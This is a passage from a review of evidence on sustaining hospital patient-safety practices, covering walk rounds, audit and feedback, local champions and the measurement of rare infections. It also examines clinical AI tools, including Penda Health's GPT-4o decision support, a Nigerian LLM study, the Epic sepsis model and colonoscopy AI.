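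The researchers could measure this only because they had written a program to read the electronic records after the manual reviews stopped. Changing the method can easily create a false decline. *Leveraging Informatics to Evaluate and Sustain Improvements in Peri-Operative Antimicrobial Prophylaxis* (Branch-Elliman, Golenbock and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test on heart operations from 2010 to 2015, in which compliance was 97.7% by manual review and 95.9% by computer. Using manual figures up to 2015 and electronic figures afterwards would have made the failure rate appear to rise from 2.3% to 4.1%, even if surgeons had changed nothing. Mull and colleagues avoided this by using the electronic measure for both periods.

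The result covers one practice in one specialty, and that practice may be unusually easy to keep up. A hospital can write a stopping time into its standard drug orders, so nobody has to remember it. BetterBirth staff had to carry out many steps at every birth, often with supplies missing. VA surgeons also had about ten years to get used to the measure, while the BetterBirth staff in India had eight months of coaching. The abstract does not compare these explanations.

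The practice may not have spread far beyond the operations that SCIP covered. *Facility type and surgical specialty are associated with suboptimal surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis*, a study of VA outpatient surgery after the stopping rule was retired, notes that the rule never applied to outpatients or to urology. In Relias Media's *Researchers*, Westyn Branch-Elliman says that specialties outside SCIP were more likely to continue antibiotics for too long. Specialties that SCIP covered may have kept the habit of stopping on time, or they may have differed before SCIP began.

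It is also unclear how much SCIP as a whole helped patients. According to The Hospitalist's *SCIP Hasn't Improved Key SSI Outcomes*, a large VA study found that following SCIP's measures had not reduced infections after surgery. That finding is weak evidence about the stopping rule, which is meant to avoid the harms of unnecessary antibiotics. Researchers would have to count those harms to know whether the rule's benefit lasted.

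### A hospital that kept its support

Practice can also drift while a programme still has support. In 2019, a large Australian hospital began a programme to help nurses and their colleagues find and solve safety problems on their own wards. The programme covered all 41 acute-care units and was still running six years later. It included daily safety meetings, a display board in every unit, an annual staff survey and training in leading improvement work for about 185 clinicians.

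For *How is practitioner-led quality and safety improvement sustained across a whole hospital?*, Peet, Tuqiri and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 staff, held workshops with 49 and observed for about 20 hours. In some units, the programme worked as its designers had hoped. Staff on one ward noticed that falls clustered around 7 a.m., an hour after patients took a drug that makes them urinate. The ward moved the dose to a time when more staff could help patients to the toilet, and reported far fewer early-morning falls.

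In other units, staff mostly did what the programme required of them. Some safety meetings consisted of one person reading out information. The people training the clinical leaders had learned to produce audits, templates and one-page reports, so they mostly taught those skills. Peet and colleagues think hospital management encouraged this by rewarding results it could count. Some units also relied on one person. One unit manager said of the work that "it's mostly me", so the programme there could end when that manager left.

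The records were a poor guide to which units were doing well. The dialysis unit's display board was out of date, yet its staff were working together on how to talk to patients about end-of-life care. In the Productive Ward hospitals, some wards still had their boards up but nobody used them.

Peet and colleagues showed that the programme's activities lasted, but they did not measure whether harm fell across the hospital, so their study does not show that patients became safer. The director of nursing who created the programme was also one of the investigators. She was not present during the fieldwork and did not see the transcripts, but she helped refine the conclusions. The study includes criticism, which is some reassurance that her involvement did not make it too favourable.

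### What ended and what declined

The programmes that lost support differ in both what they lost and what happened next:

| Programme | What ended | Follow-up | Practice | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBirth | Visits from outside coaches | 4 months | Fell, but stayed above control facilities | None found at any stage |
| MOVE ON | Training and coaching | 20 weeks | Fell in three hospitals and rose in three | No clear change in length of stay |
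| Dutch bowel surgery | A national collaborative | 3 to 6 years | Fell in 7 of 10 hospitals | Recovery time mostly held, but stays lengthened |
| Productive Ward | Funding and dedicated staff | Up to 10 years | Some routines lasted, but most improvement work stopped | Not reliably measured |
| SCIP antibiotic rule | Manual review and public reporting | About 4 years | Held | Not measured |

The changes that lasted best were ones that staff did not have to choose again each time, such as a reorganised storeroom and perhaps a standard drug order. Those that faded needed effort or attention at every birth, shift or meeting. This difference may explain why some changes lasted, but that is only a hypothesis, because the programmes were few and differed in many other ways. A health system could still use it to decide where to keep paying for support. For example, it could stop reviewing the antibiotic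 rule by hand but continue to coach birth attendants.

These studies probably make sustainment look more common than it is, because researchers are more likely to follow programmes and sites that did well. The Dutch study followed only the 10 of the collaborative's 33 hospitals that had met its standard for early success. Keystone's long-term results exclude the 13 units that left. Hospitals that have dropped a programme also have little reason to keep collecting data on it.

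Suppose that 100 hospitals all follow a practice 80% of the time when support ends. Half stay at 80% and half fall to 40%, so the true average becomes 60%. If 45 of the hospitals that kept going still report their figures, but only 15 of those that lapsed do, the reported average is:

(45 × 80% + 15 × 40%) ÷ 60 = 70%

Half of the decline is missing from the data, even though every hospital that reported did so accurately. Researchers could reduce this bias by using records that hospitals keep anyway, as the VA study did, because hospitals still record their patients' drugs after losing interest in the programme.

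## Tests of executive sponsorship, feedback and local champions

Staff in hospitals that keep a safety practice going often credit a committed executive, regular data or a respected colleague. Hospitals where the practice lapsed may have had these too, so researchers need to compare sites that have each one with similar sites that don't. They have made some of these comparisons, but most tested whether it helps staff to improve, not whether it helps them to keep the improvement.

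### What an executive sponsor does

Keystone put an executive on every ICU's team, so its results can't show what an executive adds. Researchers have learned more from executive walk rounds, in which a senior manager visits a ward and asks staff what might harm patients. The idea comes from industry, where Hewlett-Packard called its version "management by walking around" and Toyota's managers make similar visits to see problems where they occur.

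The programmes that researchers have tested ask for a visit about once a month at most, and much of the sponsor's work falls in the weeks between:

1. The executive spends 30 minutes to two hours on the unit, watching the work or asking about near misses, recent harm and what managers could do to make the work safer.
2. A patient-safety officer lists the problems that staff raise, and the managers decide which to tackle and who is responsible for each.
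3. Over the following weeks, the executive finds money, settles problems that involve other departments, or frees staff to work on a solution.
4. The unit's manager or the safety officer tells staff what the hospital has done.

Nurses in one hospital were keeping gowns and gloves on patients' meal tables. The hospital ordered storage carts, and the first arrived six days after the executive's visit. A ward nurse could have spotted the problem but probably could not have bought the carts.

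### Trials of executive visits

Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, randomly assigned 23 units in one large teaching hospital to receive either three visits from executives, four weeks apart, or none. Staff raised 12 main concerns, and the hospital had addressed eight of them by the follow-up survey, one to three months after the visits ended. On a 100-point scale of attitudes to safety, nurses averaged 78.3 in the visited units and 77.9 in the others.

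Thomas and colleagues still conclude that the visits improved attitudes, because nurses who attended one averaged 81.0, while control-unit nurses who had not attended averaged 74.9. But nurses were not randomly assigned to attend. Visits took place only during the day, so night staff missed them, and some nurses may have stayed away because they had little faith in management.

The control group's figures suggest this comparison is misleading. Control nurses averaged 77.9 overall and those who had not attended a visit averaged 74.9, so the remaining control nurses must have averaged roughly 82. These nurses had joined a visit while working on another unit, were unsure whether they had, or did not answer the question. They were at least as positive as the nurses who attended visits on their own units. Nurses who firmly say they did not attend may simply be less positive about the hospital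 in general.

A larger trial had a worse result. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, randomly chose 24 of 92 US hospitals for an 18-month programme. Several senior managers visited the same work area, held an open meeting with its staff, agreed on solutions and moved to another area after about three months. Nurses rated whether quality and safety were improving on a five-point scale. Their average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the programme areas and stayed at about 3.8 in the control areas. After adjustment, the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points (standard error 0.08), so the true effect could be close to zero but is unlikely to be a worthwhile gain.

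The programme did take place, and on average staff in each area identified 19 problems, of which managers acted on 11. Managers' failure to act on the other eight may have annoyed the people who raised them. Repeated questions about hazards may also have made nurses more aware of what was wrong, which would lower their ratings even if care stayed the same. Tucker and Singer could not check this against harm because the hospitals would not share their incident data.

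In the 24 areas that rated their problems, nurses gave higher scores where more of the solved problems were easy. An increase of 27 percentage points in the share of easy problems was associated with scores about 0.27 points higher. (Tucker and Singer's text gives 1.0 points, but their regression implies that this is the difference between areas where none of the solved problems were easy and areas where all of them were.) Solving the most dangerous problems made no clear difference to the scores. This is a poor reason to leave dangerous problems unsolved, because nurses may notice a new cart sooner than a lower risk of a rare accident.

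Areas also did better when managers made an executive responsible for more of the problems. These differences were not randomly assigned, so well-run areas may have found it easier both to fix problems and to involve executives.

The trial is a better guide to what happens at scale than a study of volunteers, because Tucker and Singer picked the hospitals. But it tested brief visits by a group of managers. CUSP, the Michigan culture programme, pairs one executive with one unit for much longer, and the trial provides little evidence about that arrangement.

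### Whether staff heard back

Leadership walk rounds may do little good if staff never hear what came of them. Sexton, Adair and colleagues (2017), in *Providing feedback following Leadership WalkRounds is associated with better patient safety culture*, surveyed 16,797 staff in 31 Michigan hospitals. Only about a quarter said they had heard about risks their hospital had reduced because of walk rounds.

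Sexton and colleagues divided the hospitals' 829 work settings into four groups by the share of staff who had received feedback, which averaged 53% in the top group and 5% in the bottom group. The top group had better scores on 10 of 12 measures, including teamwork, safety climate and burnout. Scores for workload and work-life balance did not differ, which is some evidence that staff in the top group were not just more positive about everything.

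The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show which came first. Executives may prefer to visit wards where they feel welcome, and a well-managed ward is more likely both to pass on news and to have contented staff. Four of the researchers also worked for the company that ran the survey and sells it to hospitals. A later survey of "positive" walk rounds, summarised by AHRQ, found similar associations, but it can't establish cause either. A fairly cheap trial could test for cause by giving every ward the same visits and sending a randomly chosen half of the wards a written account of what the hospital did afterwards.

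### Leadership Saves Lives

Leadership Saves Lives tried to lower deaths from heart attacks in ten US hospitals by changing how their staff worked together. Curry, Linnander and colleagues (2015) explain in *Organizational culture change in U.S. hospitals* that earlier research had linked hospitals' culture to their performance, but few studies had tried to change the culture and then measured patient outcomes.

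Each hospital formed a coalition of clinicians, administrators and others, which worked with the researchers for two years. They aimed to improve learning and problem-solving, support from senior managers, and psychological safety (feeling able to speak up without being punished). The main outcome was the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days, adjusted for differences between patients.

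The same team restates the result in *Mitigating structural racism to reduce inequities in sepsis outcomes*, its plan for a later study. The death rate fell by 1.07 percentage points in the six hospitals where culture changed substantially and by 0.23 points in the other four (p = 0.027 for the difference). That difference would mean about eight fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

This is more encouraging than the trials of executive visits, but weaker evidence. All ten hospitals had the programme, so the comparison is between those that responded to it and those that did not. A capable new chief of cardiology might improve both a hospital's culture and its treatment of heart attacks, with or without a coalition. The average fall across all ten was about 0.7 points, but without a comparison group outside the programme, we cannot tell how much of that would have happened anyway.

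The study also does not isolate the effect of sponsorship. The coalitions included people who would count as local champions as well as executives, and the researchers were still helping during the two years the result covers.

### Audit and feedback

Clinicians are not very good at judging their own performance, and feedback is meant to correct this. According to *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*, seeing a gap between actual and desired practice can prompt people to close it if they are motivated and able to. For example, a nurse who learns that her unit often skips chlorhexidine can't do much about it if the hospital doesn't stock any.

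Researchers have tested feedback far more thoroughly than executive visits. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has reviewed the trials several times. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025; current edition dated 2026) covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. In most of them, doctors received the feedback, usually about prescribing or ordering tests.

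In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback and counted how often staff followed the desired practice, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, enough to raise a rate of 70% to about 73%. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss. When Ivers and colleagues pooled the trials in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to larger ones, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2).

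The typical gain has shrunk from one review to the next:

| Cochrane review | Median improvement | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7 points | 2 to 11 |
| Later review of 140 trials | 4.3 points | 0.5 to 16 |
| 2025 | 2.7 points | 0.0 to 8.6 |

The 2003 figure comes from *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, and the figure for the 140 trials from *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. The reviews used different methods, so part of the decline may not be real. Clinicians in newer trials may also have already been practising better at the start. Ivers and colleagues found larger effects where initial practice was worse. The same floor effect limits infection programmes in hospitals with low infection rates.

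The trials seldom tested feedback alone. More than half of the groups also received some form of education, and effects were larger when staff got more kinds of help. The average effect therefore probably overstates what a hospital would gain by only sending out figures.

Effects were also larger when:

- the data described the individual's own practice, not the team's;
- the comparison was with top performers or a set standard;
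- a local champion whom the person already knew took part;
- the feedback included discussion, not just a lecture or a written report;
- someone helped staff to use the data and make a plan to improve.

Most of these findings come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, so they are leads for further research more than firm rules. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback, however, support showing people how they compare with their peers and helping them identify the most important things to fix.

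An ICU's infection rate reflects the whole team's work rather than any one clinician's. An infection may appear days after a central line is inserted, and by then several doctors and nurses have handled the line.

Repetition is the feature of feedback most relevant to sustainment. Feedback given more than once was associated with larger effects in the review of 140 trials but with smaller effects in the 2025 review, which surprised the researchers. Staff may tire of repeated reports, or trial teams may repeat feedback mainly when a practice is hard to change. Ivers and colleagues did not test what happens when feedback stops.

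Pronovost and colleagues also could not tell whether the low infection rates in Michigan would have lasted without feedback, because showing units their own rates was part of the programme.

### Feedback when harm is rare

A successful programme also makes its own outcome feedback less useful. At the end of Keystone's three-year follow-up, the median unit had 456 catheter days in a quarter, and the mean infection rate was 1.1 per 1,000. A unit with both figures would expect:

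456 × 1.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 infections a quarter

If infections occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If staff stopped following the bundle and the true rate returned to 2.7, the median before the programme, the unit would average 1.2 infections a quarter but would still have none in about 29% of quarters.

A quarter without infections is therefore only about twice as likely in the good unit as in the relapsed unit (61 ÷ 29). Bad quarters do not distinguish the two units much better. If managers investigated whenever a unit had two or more infections, they would miss the relapsed unit in about 65% of quarters and investigate the good unit needlessly in about 9%. These figures assume that the unit counts its infections consistently, which the English ICUs did not always do.

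A simple rule gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events. Let p be the chance of an infection on any one catheter day. The chance of no infections in n days is (1 − p)^n. To find the upper 95% limit, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were any higher than this, a run of n days without an infection would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule works for any rare event, as long as the trials are independent and the risk stays the same throughout. For a unit with 456 catheter days a quarter, it gives:

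| Time without an infection | Catheter days | Upper limit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 456 | 6.6 |
| 1 year | 1,824 | 1.6 |
| 18 months | 2,736 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 3,648 | 0.8 |

After one quarter without an infection, the unit's true rate could still be more than twice what the median Michigan unit had before the programme. It would need 18 months without an infection to show that its rate is no higher than 1.1. But a unit whose true rate is 1.1 has only a 5% chance of going that long without an infection, so most units with that rate could not show it this way.

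Staff see only that no infections have occurred. A banner showing the number of weeks since the last infection may be good for morale, but the number can keep rising for months after people have stopped using the checklist. A team that sees a long run without infections may also reasonably conclude that it can spend its time on something else.

Process measures give an earlier warning because every line insertion provides information, whether or not the patient becomes infected. Suppose a unit inserts 40 lines a quarter, and the share of insertions in which staff follow every step falls from 90% to 60%. If managers investigate whenever staff miss a step in 10 or more of the 40, they have about a 98% chance of catching the decline in its first quarter. A unit still at 90% would trigger a false alarm about once in 200 quarters.

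Those figures assume that the records are honest and that the steps really prevent infections.

Infection counts remain useful for large groups of units. Across 100 units of this size, a health system would expect about 50 infections a quarter at a rate of 1.1 and about 123 at a rate of 2.7, a difference that chance would almost never produce. It makes sense for each unit to track what its staff do while the health system tracks infections across all units. The system-wide count would still miss a relapse in one or two units, so it can't replace observation on the ward.

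### Local champions

Champions are supposed to work through trust. *Local opinion leaders*, a Cochrane review (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), describes opinion leaders as people whom others see as credible and trustworthy, and who spread good practice, for example through informal one-to-one teaching.

A champion may not be an opinion leader, because a hospital usually appoints its champion and may choose whoever is available or keen rather than someone whose opinion colleagues respect. A programme can therefore report a champion at every site even though staff at some sites take little notice of theirs.

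The effect of champions is hard to test because they are nearly always introduced alongside something they promote, such as training, reminders or new equipment. If one group of hospitals gets a champion and a training course while the other gets nothing, the trial can't separate their effects. To isolate the champion's effect, the trial needs to give both groups the same course and only one group a champion. PReCePT's trial did not make this comparison because it funded a midwife champion in every unit.

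In the feedback trials, Ivers and colleagues found larger effects when a local champion took part and already had a relationship with the person receiving the feedback. This is some indirect evidence that trust matters more than the champion's title. But a hospital where such relationships exist may also be a friendlier place to work, and that alone could make staff more willing to change.

A champion probably needs time and seniority as well as trust. Many lead clinicians in the EPOCH trial lacked time, and the consultant who led the changes in Matching Michigan's transformed unit had seniority. One champion may not be enough when a practice crosses departments, as magnesium sulfate does.

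These observations come from programmes that differed in many ways, so they don't show how much each quality contributes. But they suggest that before a health system announces a champion, it should ask staff whom they would listen to, then pay for some of that person's time.

Relying on one champion per site is also a risk. If 20% of champions leave each year (an invented figure), about half of a programme's sites will have lost theirs after three years. If each site has two champions who leave independently, about 24% of sites will have lost both by then. A second champion requires time and money, but may be cheaper than restarting a programme at half of the sites.

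But champions' departures are not always independent. Two friends on the same ward may leave together because they dislike a new manager. If the first champion did most of the work personally, as one unit manager in the Australian hospital programme did, the second may not know how to take over.

### Conditions that arrive together

Keystone hospitals had executive sponsorship, feedback and local champions at the same time. If such a programme succeeds, staff can credit any of the three. Hospitals that agree to all three are also likely to be better organised and more eager to improve than those that refuse.

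Interviews with successful teams alone can't show whether champions help a practice last. Suppose that 80 of 100 hospitals have a champion, and that champions make no difference to whether the practice lasts. If it lasts in 40 hospitals, about 32 of them will have a champion. Researchers who interview only those 40 will hear about champions at most of them, but won't learn that champions are about as common at the other 60.

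The Dutch bowel-surgery study is an example. Ament and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the ten hospitals that had done best in the original collaborative, partly because they expected to learn more about sustainment there. The interviewees made the sensible suggestions of internal audit and feedback, short refresher meetings, reminders and a coordinator. But most of the ten hospitals used several such strategies, and adherence had fallen in seven of the ten, so it must have fallen in at least three hospitals that used them. The other 23 hospitals in the collaborative might have used the same strategies with even less success.

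### Starting a practice and keeping it going

Feedback has the best evidence for helping staff to start or improve a practice. The gain is positive on average but usually small, and hospitals with poor practice can expect more. It is much less clear whether feedback has to continue for the gain to last. Surgeons in VA hospitals still stopped antibiotics on time after public reporting ended, so some practices can last without it.

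The argument for having an executive sponsor at the start is that only an executive can remove certain obstacles. In Michigan, many more hospitals stocked chlorhexidine within six weeks of a letter to their chief executives. Randomised trials do not support executive visits that only show interest, and one suggests that such visits can do harm. A hospital with little executive time should use it to fix problems and tell staff about the results.

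Sponsorship is also hard to sustain. Tucker and Singer cite an earlier walk-round programme that only two of seven hospitals continued for three years. The programme's published results covered only those two. In their own trial, two of the 24 hospitals dropped out after heavy turnover among senior managers. A programme that relies on an executive therefore needs a plan for replacing that person, as it does for a champion.

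Champions seem promising for starting a practice, particularly when staff already trust them. The evidence on whether they help sustain it comes mainly from staff's own accounts, and there is a risk that the champion may leave.

A health system could test what sustains a practice by withdrawing support at random. It might take 80 hospitals that have followed a practice well for a year, with feedback, a sponsor and a paid champion, and stop the feedback in 40 of them, chosen at random. It could make two more independent random selections, of 40 hospitals to lose the sponsor's visits and 40 to lose the champion's paid time. Every hospital would help test all three types of support, and the health system could use routine records from the next two years to see which losses mattered. The sites would have to agree in advance to restore the support if adherence to the practice fell below a set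 level.

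## Hospitals and clinics that deploy AI

Some AI tools in hospitals are themselves safety interventions, such as a program that warns a clinician about a possible mistake. Others do a different job, such as writing notes, and the hospital needs safety practices to keep them from causing harm, such as testing them before use and monitoring them afterwards. Many of the tools used as safety interventions need these practices too, because they can also make errors.

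The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship but is not a doctor.

### Penda's AI safety net

Penda's tool, AI Consult, is a safety intervention. It uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model made by OpenAI, to check clinicians' decisions while the patient is still in the clinic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

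1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on to the next part.
2. The software sends the record so far to the model, with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
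4. The clinician decides what to do. If they change the record, the tool checks it again.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert from the tool about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful and says few are wrong.

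An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only if the clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues say that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found lower use in the system's logs, 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, though the rate rose from 4% to 47% in that time. The 60% figure may describe a later month, since use was still growing when the logs ended.

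Clinicians mostly clicked the button when a case seemed difficult. This is a weakness in a safety tool, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask for help. Dislike of the tool does not explain the low use, since 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of its answers were positive. Some early answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a short version, which became the most popular.

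The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Penda first considered checking each record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to loosen the rules for red alerts because the alerts kept appearing for details that its clinicians did not usually record.

### Before and after active support

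From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

In the first month, clinicians had training but no further encouragement. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", those where the tool's last check of some part of the record still showed a serious problem. At the start, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts was making little difference.

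Penda then added three kinds of support, which closely resemble the champions and feedback used in hospital programmes:

- Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others every week.
- Managers measured how often each clinician left visits in red, and offered personal coaching.
- Clinicians saw how their own figures compared with their colleagues', and Penda praised those who used the tool well.

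By the end, the share of visits left in red had fallen to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts but was still 40% among those who did not. For clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from earlier alerts.

Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less common errors were in the group with the tool:

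| Type of error | First month (95% interval) | With active support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues plausibly attribute the larger later effect to active support, but Penda was also repairing the tool. During the first month it found that answers arrived too slowly to be useful, and it rewrote the software to return them in under three seconds on average. It also adjusted the alerts, which clinicians could not always see. Better software could explain much of the improvement, and we can't use the comparison group to separate the effect of the software changes from that of the support, because that group had neither the alerts nor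 the coaching.

The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives p-values of about 0.04 for history, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis. To isolate the effect of support, Penda would have had to give everyone the repaired tool and coach only a random half of them.

The reported figures imply that the raters still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. They found an error in about a third of visits even when the tool's last check of the treatment was green. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

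However, visits took longer with the tool, typically lasting 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Patients in the AI group also did not clearly feel better than the others. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other patients said they had not improved (p = 0.23), but about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and another ten for Penda. Blinding the raters limits the scope for bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

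The main period lasted only seven weeks, with the coaching still under way, so it provides little evidence about whether the effects would last. One discouraging early sign was that the clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first but got worse again before the study ended.

### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a trial in all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

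Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55–1.08). Michigan Public reports only the adjusted result, as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

The adjustment matters because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. At one busy clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the raw comparison is misleading. But the evidence of a benefit is weak, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance.

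The trial could detect only a large effect. Its planners aimed to enroll enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Hospitals have the same problem with infections, which are too rare for a single unit to tell whether its practice is working.

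Process measures were more encouraging. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the group with the tool. But the groups did not differ in correct antibiotic use, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

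The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not say whether the champions and coaching continued, so it is unclear whether clinicians ignored alerts because the earlier encouragement had stopped. The trial's measure also differs from the earlier one. A clinician who partly follows a red alert may turn it yellow, and the visit would then not count as left in red.

The first version of the tool had been available in all 16 clinics during 2024, so the clinicians in the comparison group were not new to AI. If they had learned from it, or from colleagues who still had the tool, the trial would understate the tool's benefit. Penda also audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback before the trial. Clinics that don't do this might gain more from the tool, or might find it harder to get clinicians to use it.

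This trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation funded it and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. One of them, Robert Korom, had told TIME after the first study that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. Once an organisation is reluctant to withhold a tool from its clinicians, it becomes harder to run the larger trial that could show whether patients benefit.

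### Reviewers who had met the patient

Both Penda studies judged the quality of care mainly from written records. An AI tool that prompts clinicians to write more can make those records look better even if the care is the same, and at Penda the notes became longer.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this possibility in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and then revised it after seeing a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic saw each patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The doctor later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. (A software fault revealed the order of the plans at first, so these ratings cover only the last 491 patients.)

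After reading the model's comments, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the comments were helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers also ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that would have been negative.

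The Nigerian study shows that reviewers reading the notes can see an improvement that a doctor who knows the patient can't. It does not show that Penda's reviewers were wrong, because it used a different tool and staff with less training.

It also tests a common safety practice for AI tools, having a person check the output. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of Penda's tool, also found that clinicians adopted its harmful and beneficial suggestions at different rates. Use of the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes in only 8.0% of visits. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will filter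 out bad advice just because they are free to reject it.

### Sepsis alerts and colonoscopy

Other AI tools show how a good early result can weaken at new sites. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hundreds of US hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported that the model's accuracy was 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

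In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At a commonly used alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight patients flagged by an alert had sepsis.

Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the original version's accuracy fell to about the level of chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to treat the patient. The model had partly been detecting doctors' existing suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered. Such a model can look accurate when tested on old records but give staff no new information.

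A different sepsis model had a better result at the University of California San Diego. Deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced it. This was a before-and-after study at the institution that built the model, so it has the same weaknesses as a hospital pilot with striking results.

In colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous, and an AI tool can mark suspicious areas on the video. In 2023, Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected at least one such growth in 44% of patients with the tool and 36% without it. The same year, Ladabaum and colleagues found no improvement when a US academic centre simply made the tool available in routine practice. Doctors in trials know that researchers are counting what they find, and may pay more attention to the marks.

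The tool may also affect how doctors work without it. At four Polish centres that had introduced it, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' workload could explain the drop. But if doctors lose skills, a hospital that stops using an AI tool could be worse off than before it adopted the tool. At Penda, by contrast, clinicians made fewer serious first mistakes as they gained experience with their AI tool, although nobody tested them after taking it away.

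### How many hospitals test and monitor their tools

The sepsis model's failure at Michigan is a reason to test each tool on a hospital's own patients. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy with their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals were more likely to do these checks if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models.

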